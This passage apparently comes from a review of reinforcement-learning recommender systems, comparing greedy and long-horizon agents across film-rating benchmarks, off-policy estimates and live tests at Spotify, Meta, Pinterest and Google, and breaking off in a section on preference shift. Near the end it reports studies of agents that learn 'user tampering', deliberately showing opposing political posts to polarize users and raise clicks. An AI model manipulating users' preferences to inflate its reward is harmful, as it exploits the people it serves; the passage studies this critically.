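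In tests on public film-rating data, a greedy model did about as well as agents that planned ahead. In live tests at large companies, systems that accounted for the later effects of their recommendations beat systems that did not, sometimes by a wide margin. Only one of those live tests reported on variety, and it found no change.

### Film ratings, where greedy choice is enough

In *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022) used EachMovie, two sizes of MovieLens, and Netflix, which are public datasets that researchers often use to compare reinforcement learners. For each of the four datasets, they trained a network to simulate users by predicting how a person would rate a film, given the films they had already rated. Each test started from a person's first 40 interactions and ran for 40 recommendations, with the predicted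 rating as the reward.

The most useful comparison is between DQNR, a Q-learner with γ = 0.95, and GreedyRM, the same model with γ = 0. The table gives average predicted ratings for both, as well as for NICF, another Q-learner, and a system that recommends whatever is most popular. EachMovie's rating scale goes higher than those of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Most popular | DQNR | NICF | GreedyRM |
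|---|---|---|---|---|
| EachMovie | 4.021 | 5.079 | 5.075 | 5.116 |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 4.353 | 4.689 | 4.677 | 4.680 |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 4.002 | 4.483 | 4.478 | 4.536 |
| Netflix | 3.680 | 4.608 | 4.655 | 4.689 |

GreedyRM ranked first on three of the four datasets and was within 0.01 of DQNR on the fourth. The average ratings of the reinforcement learning methods gradually fell as Lee and colleagues raised the discount factor γ from 0 towards 0.99.

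This could mean that the data contain no delayed effects, or that the agents failed to learn the ones that exist. To find out which, Lee and colleagues searched the simulator directly for good sequences of films. They used beam search, which extends the ten best partial sequences at every step and drops the rest. Greedy choice reached 98.4% of the beam search's score on the smaller MovieLens dataset and at least 99.6% on the others. They concluded that these datasets may be unsuitable for testing long-term recommenders, and that every such test should include a greedy baseline.

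The conclusion about the datasets is convincing because a rating records what someone thought of one film, not whether they came back to the site. Every simulated session also lasted 40 steps, so no policy could gain by keeping people interested longer.

The experiments are weaker evidence about planning in general. GreedyRM predicts ratings with the same network architecture as the simulated user that scores it, so the two probably make similar mistakes, which would favour GreedyRM. Planning also had little room to improve results on the smaller MovieLens dataset, where over 99% of GreedyRM's recommendations already had a predicted rating above 4 out of 5. Beam search is itself rather greedy. With thousands of films available, a sequence that starts by giving up half a star will soon fall behind ten others, and the search will drop it before reaching any later benefit. Lee and colleagues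 did not measure diversity.

Researchers more often test recommenders on predicting the next click in recorded data, which is even less informative about planning. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2023) argues that such tests cannot reflect the supposed benefits of reinforcement learning and that they hide serious flaws in some agents. *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (Labarca Silva, Parra and Toro Icarte, 2024) and *Reassessing the Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems for Sequential Recommendation* (Rajapakse and Jannach) both start by asking why a method for long-term reward scores well on a test of the very next item. One possible answer is that the extra reinforcement learning loss simply helps a model summarize the user's history, as the Q-head does in SQN.

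Even a result that favours a higher γ is then hard to interpret. In *Integrating Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers for Sequential Recommendation* (2023), accuracy on a large MovieLens dataset rose slightly as γ went from 0.1 to 0.6, then fell. Accuracy here measures how well the model predicts the next film, so the result doesn't show which γ leaves users most satisfied.

### A slate simulation with too short a horizon

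A simulator can include delayed effects, but the agent's planning horizon has to be long enough to cover them. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pantea (2022) compared two agents that recommend slates (lists of items shown together). Each slate had two items from a catalogue of ten.

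The first agent, FullSlateQ, learns a separate value for every ordered slate. Ten items make 10 × 9 = 90 slates of two, or 720 slates of three. The second, SlateQ, comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), which also describes a live experiment on YouTube. SlateQ learns one long-term value per item and combines them according to how likely the user is to choose each one:

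$$Q(s, \text{slate}) = \sum_{i \in \text{slate}} P(i \mid s, \text{slate})\, Q(s, i)$$

If a user picks the first item with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and their long-term values are 4 and 6, the slate is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. The agent learns ten values instead of 90.

Users spent 10.57% more time on SlateQ's recommendations than on FullSlateQ's, averaged over three settings in which their interests stayed fixed, shifted a little or shifted often. This gain has little to do with planning, since both agents used the same discount factor, γ = 0.5. FullSlateQ had apparently learned almost nothing, since it did at most 1% better than random recommendations.

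Pantea observed that both agents behaved myopically, choosing items that matched the user's current interests. An agent that plans ahead should favour quality, because simulated users start with 500 units of time and each item they watch gives back a small part of the time it took, with better items giving back more. Average quality stayed at about 0.67, close to the 0.64 to 0.66 of random recommendations.

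This result was almost inevitable at γ = 0.5. Items last about five units, so a session takes about a hundred steps, and the extra time comes at the very end. A reward only 20 steps away keeps about a millionth of its weight. There was also little to gain. For a typical user, an item of average quality gives back about 6% of the time spent on it and one of high quality about 9%, so always choosing high quality would increase total viewing by only about 4%. Pantea tested no other discount factor and did not measure diversity.

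### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Logs from real users don't depend on a simulator's artificial rules, but they only record what happened under the old policy. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to sessions that the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce.

Suppose the logging policy showed topic A 80% of the time and topic B 20%, and a new policy would show A 40% of the time and B 60%. Each A in a session then gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each B gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. For a session of two steps, the weights multiply:

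| Session | Share of the log | Weight | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.64 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 |
| A, B | 0.16 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 2 |
| B, A | 0.16 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 |
| B, B | 0.04 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 |

The old policy averaged 1.32 likes per session. Multiplying each row's share, weight and likes, then adding up the rows, gives 1.48, which is exactly what the new policy would average.

Because 4% of the sessions carry 36% of the weight, a few unusual users can swing the estimate, and this gets worse with every step. The average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2 for one step and 2ⁿ for n steps, so the variance of the weights is 2ⁿ − 1. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of sessions by dividing the actual number by the average squared weight. By this rule, a million sessions are equivalent to 250,000 at two steps, about 1,000 at ten steps, and about one at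 20 steps.

Capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces bias. With a cap of 5, the estimate above falls from 1.48 to 1.32, and the new policy's estimated advantage disappears. The largest weights fall on recommendations the old policy rarely made, so logs are least reliable for evaluating the policies that would widen exposure most.

In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion music interactions. Their agent learns by REINFORCE, which makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The reward was 1 for a like plus 0.1 times the fraction of the track played, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 over a session. During training, they multiplied the weights of up to ten steps and capped the product at 0.5.

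The agent was compared with two models that do not plan. Both predict the next track, but one trains only on tracks that users liked or played to the end. All the results are estimates from logs, made in three ways. The first uses importance weights capped at 10. The second uses a separate model to predict users' feedback. The third, called doubly robust, starts from that model's predictions and corrects their errors with importance weights.

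| Estimated reward per session | Next track | Liked or finished tracks | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | 1.307 | 1.332 | 1.468 |
| Feedback model | 0.528 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| Doubly robust | 0.605 | 0.618 | 0.631 |

REINFORCE beats the better baseline by 10% when estimated with importance weights, 2% with the doubly robust method and only 0.2% with the feedback model. The real sessions in the log earned 0.586, less than half the importance-weighted estimates. Matveev and colleagues give no margins of error for these estimates. They also did not train a version of their agent with γ = 0, so even the 2% lead may come from the training method rather than from planning ahead.

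Without importance weights in training, the planner's doubly robust estimate fell to 0.613, below that of the model that learned only from liked or finished tracks. A planner can therefore do worse than a greedy model if its training doesn't correct for how the logs were collected.

A recommender that scores better offline may not perform better with real users. An earlier version of Xu and colleagues' JD.com recommender improved some offline reward scores but produced no significant change in engagement when they tested it live. Matveev and colleagues did not measure diversity.

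### Live tests at Spotify, Meta and Pinterest

Live tests assign users to policies at random, so they need no such correction. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes podcast recommendations at Spotify. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes a change to how Meta's auctions choose which recommendations to show. Researchers at Pinterest built *RecoMind* for a video feed.

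| | Spotify | Meta | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 60 days, no discount | about two weeks, γ ≈ 0.8 per day | one session, γ = 0.75 per video |
| Reward | days on which the user plays the show | conversions, such as purchases or subscriptions | predicted chance that the user saves the video |
| Compared with | highest chance of a first listen | highest bid × conversion rate | highest chance of a save |
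| Main result | 32% more days and 81% more minutes with the show, among affected users | 4–10% more conversions | 3.7% more saves, 15.8% more views of at least ten seconds |
| Diversity | not reported | not reported | no change |

Spotify's system starts from the observation that the podcasts people are likeliest to try are often not the ones they stick with. It scores each show that a user has never heard by

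$$\text{chance of a first listen} \times (1 + \text{expected later days of listening})$$

A comedy show with a 10% chance of a first listen and one expected return day scores 0.2, while a daily news show with a 6% chance and nine expected return days scores 0.6. The old system would recommend the comedy show because it has the higher chance of a first listen. Both systems use the same estimate of that chance, so the test isolates the value of looking further ahead.

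In the first test, each user received one recommendation from a small set of shows picked by editors. For 37% of users, every policy chose the same show, and the table gives results for the rest. The long-term policy led to fewer first listens but much more listening over the next 60 days. A second test ran for nine weeks, with tens of thousands of eligible shows. In week eight, people in the long-term group spent 1.7% more time on podcasts. This is much smaller than 81%, but it covers all podcast listening in the app, and the researchers had changed only one row of recommendations.

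Maystre and colleagues also found that such effects are hard to detect. When they tried to judge a single recommendation by a user's total podcast listening over 60 days, 2.56 million users were too few to distinguish the old policy from the new one. Their method, which tracks only the recommended show and pools data on earlier discoveries, would need less than 1/120,000 as much data for the same precision.

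This focus is a drawback for anyone interested in variety. The model assumes that recommending one show has no effect on how much the user listens to others, and it adds up rewards show by show. A fifth true-crime podcast therefore gets the same reward as a first gardening podcast if the user is equally likely to play it and return to it. The calculation doesn't directly account for satiation with a topic, which made variety worthwhile in the toy example.

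At Meta, the new system added an estimate of future conversions to the existing auction score and kept that estimate below 8% of the total. It learned how many conversions follow each recommendation under the existing policy, which had also produced the logs, so it needed no importance weights. In theory, the change can only help, because any item that wins only under the new score must have a higher long-term value than the item it replaces. The proof assumes exact estimates, which no real system has.

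The six-week test had about 40 million users in each group, so the lift is probably real, but it may not come from the longer horizon. Suppose one advertiser bids $10 for an item with a 1% conversion rate, and another bids $4.90 for an item with a 2% rate. The old scores are 0.100 and 0.098, so the first item wins. Adding 0.3 times the immediate conversion rate gives 0.103 and 0.104, so the second item wins. Conversions rise even though the new score ignores later steps. A fair test of planning would compare Meta's system with one that adds only immediate conversions. The study does not report the effect on revenue.

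RecoMind comes closer to that test because both of its policies rank videos by saves. One uses the chance of an immediate save, and the other, trained with RL, uses discounted saves over the rest of the session. The RL policy was trained in a simulator built from the platform's own predictor, where a session ends when the predictor expects the user to leave. In the live test on 40 million users, people watched 8.9% more videos under the RL policy. Saves rose by less, so saves per video watched fell by about 5%. More viewing made up for the lower immediate reward, as it did for LERL on KuaiRec, but here real people decided when to leave.

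A greedy system might also achieve part of this gain. The baseline scored items only on saves. If the score had also included the chance of a long view or of leaving, it might have kept people watching without planning.

RecoMind is the only one of these studies to report on diversity, in one sentence that gives no figures and doesn't name the measure. Planning raised engagement without noticeably changing the diversity of what people saw. The short planning horizon may be one reason, because with a discount factor of γ = 0.75, a reward ten videos ahead keeps only 6% of its weight. The agent also ranked only candidates selected by an earlier stage of the system, which limited how much it could change what people saw.

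### When planning pays

Planning ahead beats greedy recommendation only when delayed effects are large. There were almost none in the film-rating data, but they were large at Spotify, because a show that someone plays every week is worth far more than one they try once.

The size of the delayed effect can vary even for a single method. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes an agent that optimizes the long-term relationship between viewers and creators at Kuaishou. The agent raised total revenue by 38.64% on a live-streaming feed, and raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021% on a short-video feed. Revenue and watch time are not directly comparable, but a relationship with a creator plausibly matters much more where viewers send paid gifts than where they swipe from clip to clip.

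Even a large delayed effect doesn't help an agent that cannot detect it. Spotify's researchers made the effect detectable by measuring return visits to one show, and RecoMind's did so by using predicted probabilities as rewards. When RecoMind's researchers instead used a reward of 1 or 0 for each event, their agent showed no improvement after 500,000 training samples. Where the delayed effect is small or hard to distinguish from noise, a higher γ mostly adds error, and greedy recommendation does as well or better.

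Planning can widen exposure only if the delayed gain also comes from variety itself. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* offers some evidence that it could. Deep engagement with diverse content was among the better predictors of which occasional users would become regular ones, even after allowing for how much each user had been shown. But only about 4% of occasional users became regulars, and people who are about to do so may explore more anyway. A more direct test is to show unfamiliar content to randomly chosen users, as Google has done in short video.

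## Google's live experiments on exploration in short video

A recommender can find out whether people like an unfamiliar video only by showing it to some of them. When Google reserved slots for new and little-seen videos on a short-video platform, the number of videos that found an audience rose sharply and, by one measure, more than doubled. But a larger supply of such videos does not by itself make anyone's feed more varied. The better evidence on individual users comes from separate Google experiments, in which an agent earned extra reward for finding topics a user had not watched recently.

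The reserved slots follow a fixed rule, and the neural linear bandit, which Google also tested, learns only from immediate responses. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender and the agents based on it learn from delayed rewards, but none of their tests included a version with γ = 0, so their gains are not evidence for planning.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

An ordinary A/B test randomly assigns users to two policies and compares the groups. Suppose the treatment group sees some untried videos, and one of them is an excellent gardening clip. The group's clicks go into the training data, and the recommender soon shows the clip to the control group too. The control group then benefits from the exploration without having to see the untried videos that turned out to be bad.

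The test can then make a useful policy look harmful. Suppose exploration lowers the treatment group's watch time by 1%, and the good videos it finds raise everyone's by 3%. Compared with a platform that never explores, the treatment group gains 2% and the control group gains 3%. The test shows a loss of about 1%, even though exploration increased watch time in both groups.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that regular A/B tests of exploration often show neutral or even negative effects on engagement. It describes experiments designed to measure the part of the benefit that such tests miss.

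### Splitting users and videos together

Google's main experimental design divides the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users see videos from only one 5% of the corpus (the catalogue of videos), with exploration turned on, while another 5% of users see videos from only a different 5%, with exploration turned off. If the first group discovers a good gardening clip, the second group cannot benefit, because the clip is not in its share of the corpus.

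Using the same percentage for both keeps the ratio of users to videos the same as on the full platform. With 100 million users and ten million videos, there are ten users per video, and 5% of each still gives ten. If 5% of users had the whole corpus, there would be only one user for every two videos, and each video would get far too little exploration.

Su and colleagues then measure the discoverable corpus, the number of videos that pass a threshold of positive interactions within a set number of days. This count doesn't account for subject matter, so 100 new dance clips add as much as 100 clips on different subjects.

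The design has practical costs. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, evaluated it for the image-sharing site Pinterest and raised three objections:

- Dividing every type of content across several search and recommendation products would be too expensive.
- People who can see only a small share of the content do not show how a change would affect people who can see all of it.
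- A smaller corpus makes recommendations worse, which limits how many experiments the company can run at once.

The second objection also applies to Google's results. Splitting the corpus works well for counting discovered videos but poorly for measuring user satisfaction, which needs a separate experiment.

### Reserved slots for new and little-seen videos

In the treatment group, Su and colleagues reserved slots for new and little-seen videos. The number of videos that passed 100 positive interactions in seven days rose by 119.4%, and the number that passed 1,000 rose by 58.5%. Over three months, the gains at higher thresholds were about 50%.

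The gain shrank as the interaction threshold rose, but it levelled off well above zero. The smaller gains at higher thresholds are more informative, because a new video needs only a little promotion to reach 100 interactions, while one that reaches thousands has probably found an audience beyond its trial run.

Creators in the treatment group also produced more discoverable videos. Early attention may have encouraged them, but the same result would occur if they carried on as before and each video had a better chance of being discovered.

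Google did not disclose the baselines, so the absolute size of the gains is unknown. A 119.4% rise in the number of new videos that pass 100 interactions could mean an increase from 0.1% of new videos to about 0.2%, or from 10% to about 22%. Such omissions are common in Google's papers. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024), which describes another of Google's live tests, leaves out absolute values and the time axis for "business compliance reasons".

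Google employees also designed, ran and wrote up these tests, and outsiders cannot repeat them because they don't have access to the platform. A company has less reason to publish a failed exploration project, so the published gains are probably larger than the average for such projects.

### Does a larger corpus satisfy more people?

Making more videos discoverable helps viewers only if they want those videos. To test this, Su and colleagues reduced the corpus for some users for four weeks and tracked the number of satisfied users each day. The number fell with the smaller corpus, which suggests that a larger one would raise it.

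That inference uses the effect of removing videos to predict the effect of adding them. People may notice missing videos more than extra ones, and the videos that exploration adds may be worth less to them than the ones the experiment removed. Four weeks is also a short time to measure an effect that supposedly builds over the long term.

Pinterest tested the question more directly. One group of users could see only content that existed before the experiment began. The other group could also see newer content, but Gudmundsson and colleagues randomly removed an equal amount of content so that both groups had the same amount to choose from. In 2025, access to newer content raised the number of successful shopping sessions by 18.5%. The gain for other sessions in North America was about a fifth as large.

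This is good evidence that fresh content is valuable, especially in shopping, where the available products keep changing. It is weaker evidence for exploration, since some new content would have reached users without help. Gudmundsson and colleagues also report that the number of content providers with a substantial share of engagement rose by 99% in a year. That figure compares two years rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes at Pinterest may have contributed.

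### The neural linear bandit

Reserved slots treat all untried videos alike. Su and colleagues also tested a neural linear bandit, which adds exploration to an existing ranking model according to how uncertain its predictions are. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network learns to predict responses as usual. Its last hidden layer turns each combination of user, video and context into a short list of numbers, φ.
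2. A linear model on top of this layer predicts the response, ŷ, as a weighted sum of the numbers in φ. For yes-or-no responses such as likes, the network's own prediction can serve as ŷ, which saves computing the weights again.
3. The bandit estimates its uncertainty from how many past examples had a similar φ.
4. It draws a random score for each video from a bell curve centred on ŷ, with a width that depends on the uncertainty, and ranks the videos by these scores. This way of exploring is called Thompson sampling.

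The score can be written as

$$\text{score} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat y,\; \alpha^2\, \phi^\top H^{-1} \phi\right), \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

The matrix H sums up the past examples, λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and α sets how much the bandit explores.

Suppose φ has only two entries, one for cooking and one for gardening, and the log contains 99 cooking examples and three gardening ones. With λ and α both 1, the variance is 1/100 for a cooking video and 1/4 for a gardening video, so the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5. If the predicted scores are 0.6 for cooking and 0.4 for gardening, a greedy recommender always shows cooking, while the bandit shows gardening about 35% of the time. After 96 more gardening examples, if the prediction is still 0.4, that share falls to about 8%.

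The uncertainty depends on a video's φ, so a cooking clip uploaded a minute ago counts as familiar if its φ resembles that of thousands of earlier cooking clips. Pinterest tested a related neural method that adds the uncertainty to the score instead of drawing at random. Engagement with fresh content was 5.8% higher than with a simple bonus for items Pinterest had rarely shown.

Google tested its bandit for six weeks on 0.3% of traffic. Fresh content did better, the number of unique topics rose by 1.25%, and the discoverable corpus grew by 5.33% on one measure and 5.66% on another. These gains are much smaller than those from reserved slots. This is unsurprising because a reserved slot guarantees exposure, while the bandit only gives videos whose appeal is uncertain a better chance in the ranking.

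The bandit's long-term benefit comes from collecting data that improve later recommendations for all users, so it could increase the number of satisfied users without modeling satiation.

### More videos to find, but not a wider feed

The discoverable corpus, like coverage, can grow while individual feeds stay narrow. If exploration finds 90 more good chess videos, a person who used to see only chess videos may still see nothing else.

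*Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that gives new items their own share of traffic, in which they compete only with each other. The system predicts how much exposure each item needs to become discoverable, because equal shares would waste traffic on items that succeed without help or fail however often people see them. It moved traffic from very popular items to less popular ones, though the paper gives no figures for the shift.

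*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025), by the same team, proposes a way to find the best users for each new video. Its filter withholds a video from any user whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average. For example, if a video satisfied 40 of its first 100 viewers, its estimated satisfaction rate under a neutral starting assumption is about 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The filter would withhold it from users with a predicted rate below about 0.30.

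In a live short-video test that split users and videos together, the filter increased the recommendable corpus by 10%, so more videos found an audience. It also cut exploratory impressions by 20%, and the exploratory videos people did see matched their predicted tastes better. The filter is an efficient way to launch new videos, but it could easily make an individual feed narrower. The paper does not report how many topics each user saw.

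### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

Google had already tested exploration with an agent that learns from delayed rewards. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that chose candidate videos for YouTube's homepage and the panel beside a video. It credited each recommendation with rewards from the following four to ten hours. A separate ranking model then decided which candidates people saw.

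To explore, the agent always included its most promising candidates and drew the rest at random, favoring videos it rated highly. This randomness did not significantly change viewing time. The next test compared two models to see whether the exploratory data helped. Both learned from the same 90% of users, but the first also learned from 5% who received no random candidates, and the second from another 5% who did. Viewing time was 0.07% higher under the second model. This design keeps exploratory data out of the first model, but it doesn't split the videos between the two groups, so it can't show how many videos were discovered through exploration.

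Correcting for the logging policy had a bigger effect on variety. The correction uses the importance weights described in the previous section, which make up for choices an old policy rarely made. Chen and colleagues illustrated the need for them using ten items with rewards from 1 to 10, where the old policy favoured the worst items. An agent trained with the weights learns to pick the best item. Without them, it chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it, so it picks the best item less than 5% of the time.

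On YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most heavily nominated videos. Viewing time did not change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos. The agent nominated a wider range of videos because its training was less biased, not because its horizon was longer. However, the ranking model may have filtered out many of these videos before anyone saw them.

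A further change adapted the agent to recommend many videos at once. Once a video is likely enough to appear among the recommendations, training stops raising its probability, which leaves room for others. Viewing time rose by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each improved system became the control for the next test, so these gains can't be added together to get a total.

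### Rewarding the discovery of new interests

The exploration described so far collects information for the recommender. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, asked instead whether exploration helps users discover something new for themselves. They made three changes to the REINFORCE agent:

- An entropy bonus rewarded it for spreading its recommendations over more items, whether or not users liked them.
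- A multiplier increased the reward when a user responded well to a video on a new topic. In the live test, the reward counted four times as much if the user had watched nothing on that topic in the past seven days.
- An extra piece of information in the user's history marked which earlier videos had been such discoveries.

If a familiar video leads to a total reward of 3 and a video on a new topic leads to 1, multiplying the second reward by 4 makes it the larger, at 4 to 3. As with other multiplied rewards, a video on a new topic receives no reward if the user ignores it.

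The table shows results on recorded data. Diversity is the share of pairs in a list that belong to different topics. Novelty is higher (closer to zero) when the items are less popular. Serendipity is the share of recommendations that were both on a new topic and welcome to the user.

| Agent | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Item novelty | Topic serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.070 | 0.784 | −10.16 | 0.037 |
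| Entropy bonus (strength 0.5) | 0.053 | 0.861 | −9.13 | 0.033 |
| Multiplier | 0.063 | 0.860 | −10.25 | 0.044 |
| Multiplier and marked history | 0.063 | 0.859 | −10.20 | 0.046 |

The entropy bonus and the multiplier produced almost the same diversity, but they affected real users differently. The entropy bonus also raised diversity and novelty in the live test, but it did not significantly improve users' overall enjoyment, and at the strength shown here the live results were slightly worse. The multiplier improved enjoyment and the number of days people returned. Marking discoveries in the history improved both further, and more of the casual users, who had been active on one to four days in a fortnight, became regular users.

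This is a strong reason not to treat diversity as a goal in itself. Variety helped when it consisted of topics people turned out to like. The kind of novelty also mattered, because a version that rewarded unfamiliar content providers instead of unfamiliar topics had no clear effect on enjoyment.

During the six-week test of the multiplier, individual users interacted with more topics each week than the control group and spread their viewing more evenly across them, and the gap grew over time. This is the most direct live evidence so far that a learner with delayed rewards can broaden what one person watches, but both groups had such a learner, so the difference came from the multiplier.

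The researchers defined a new topic loosely. They sorted videos into 10,000 clusters based on which ones people watched one after another, so two clusters might cover closely related subjects. With the seven-day window, 19% of the recorded recommendations qualified for the multiplier, compared with 12% with a one-year window. More than a third of the recommendations counted as new were therefore on topics the user had watched within the past year.

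More recently at Google, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarize what a user had already watched and suggest related but unfamiliar topics (*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*). In a live test of more than 30 days on a video platform, watch time and the number of topics people engaged with both rose by 0.04%. Because the two gains were the same size, people may simply have watched slightly more of everything.

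Videos from the proposed topics received 41% fewer impressions than videos from the summarized interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the ranking model does poorly at recommending novel content. The model may also have selected only the most appealing of the unfamiliar videos, which would raise their viewing rate even if it ranked everything correctly.

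When a user likes a video on a new topic, they may have had the interest all along, or the recommendations may have created it. The multiplier rewards the agent equally in both cases, and none of these experiments measured what people liked before the agent started recommending.

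## Agents that learn to change what users like

If recommendations can create new interests as well as reveal old ones, an agent that plans ahead can also earn reward by changing what people like until they are easier to satisfy. This preference shift is the strongest argument that long planning horizons narrow what people see. An agent that plans ahead shows more variety to someone who tires of repetition, but it may show less to someone who grows attached to whatever it repeats.

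In simulations, agents reliably learn to exploit shifts in users' preferences. However, researchers wrote the rule for how tastes change in these simulations, and there is no comparable evidence from real platforms. Greedy systems can also change tastes, so shortening the agent's planning horizon does not dependably prevent the problem. Adding a diversity reward may only lead the agent to change tastes in a different way.

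### A user who grows attached to topic A

The user in the satiation example enjoyed A less right after another A. Suppose another user has the opposite trait and comes to love A after watching two in a row:

| What the user saw last | Reward for showing A | Reward for showing B |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Two or more As in a row | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A greedy agent alternates between A and B, because topic A gives more reward after a B (0.5 against 0.4) and topic B gives more after a single A (0.6 against 0.5). The agent averages 0.55 per step and never shows the two As in a row that lead to the higher reward.

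Now take an agent that plans, and a user who has just seen one A. Showing A again costs 0.1 now, but every later A pays 0.9, so this plan is worth 0.5 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ). Alternating, with B first, is worth (0.6 + 0.5γ)/(1 − γ²). Multiplying both by 1 − γ², the agent should stay with A if

$$0.5(1-\gamma^2) + 0.9\gamma(1+\gamma) > 0.6 + 0.5\gamma, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma^2 + \gamma > 0.25.$$

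This holds for any γ above (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.21. Beyond that point the agent shows only A.

Patience therefore changes the agent's recommendations in opposite ways for the two users. With γ at 0, the agent repeats A for the user who tires of it and alternates for the user who could grow attached to it. With γ at 0.9, it alternates for the first user and repeats A for the second.

The agent can also learn about the habit more easily from noisy clicks. At γ = 0.9, starting the habit at once is worth 8.60, compared with 8.02 if the agent shows one more B first. This difference of 0.58 is about fourteen times what the agent lost by delaying in the satiation example. It is larger because a habit increases reward at every later step, while refreshing a tired topic increases it only at the next step.

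A feed of only A is worth 0.5 per step by the user's starting tastes, slightly less than the 0.55 from alternating, but 0.9 by the tastes the user ends up with. We can't tell from these numbers whether the change in tastes is bad, because the same table could describe someone who learns to enjoy opera or someone who gets hooked on gambling clips.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) formally defined this behaviour and trained an agent that learned it. They start from a causal diagram of the MDP. In its simplest form, a recommendation affects the next state, such as a record of recent clicks, and the state determines the reward. But suppose Alice and Bob both click on three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The agent has the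 same record for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for the user's actual interests. The diagram then has a second route from action to reward:

$$\text{recommendation} \rightarrow \text{user's interests} \rightarrow \text{later clicks} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

User tampering is "learnable" if the agent can raise its expected reward by changing users' interests. An agent "exploits" it if its policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests. This definition is very broad and covers influence whether or not it is harmful. For example, if getting bored with cooking videos counts as a change of interests, an agent that varies its recommendations to prevent boredom is also tampering.

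In the experiment, an agent recommends 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for each click. It trains on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. The centrist starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a centrist post and 20% for the rest.

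The rule for preference shift draws on research that found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarization. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on later left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Right-wing users react the same way to left-wing posts, and the centrist's preferences do not change. The agent learns by Q-learning with γ = 0.999, so a click on the last post counts about 97% as much as a click on the first. Its only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked.

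The agent's learned policy for left-wing users has three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it shows left-wing and centrist posts, which lets it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it shows mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicks. In the second half it shows mostly left-wing posts, which the user now clicks more often. For right-wing users the policy is the same with left and right swapped, and the centrist user gets centrist posts. The same phases appeared with users the agent had not encountered in training.

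Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simple baseline, which shows random posts for the first third of the session and then shows posts only from whichever source has the best record so far. It earned a similar total reward. They see this as a further reason for concern, because the agent learned to tamper every time they retrained it, even though a safer policy would have earned about as much. But about a third of the baseline's random posts come from the opposing side, so it also polarizes users, though less. A greedy agent, or one that never shows opposing posts, would have been a better comparison. Without one, the experiment does not show how many clicks the tampering gains.

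Measures of exposure diversity would not detect this agent. Suppose a left-wing user sees four left-wing and four centrist posts, then seven right-wing ones, then fifteen left-wing ones. The entropy over the three sources is 1.29 bits out of a possible 1.58, which suggests a politically balanced feed. Thirty left-wing posts in a row would have an entropy of 0, but under the rules of this simulation they would not change the user's opinions.

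### Forecasting shifts and penalizing them

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that before a company deploys a recommender, it should forecast how the recommender would change people's preferences. The company can then train the agent to avoid changes that look suspicious.

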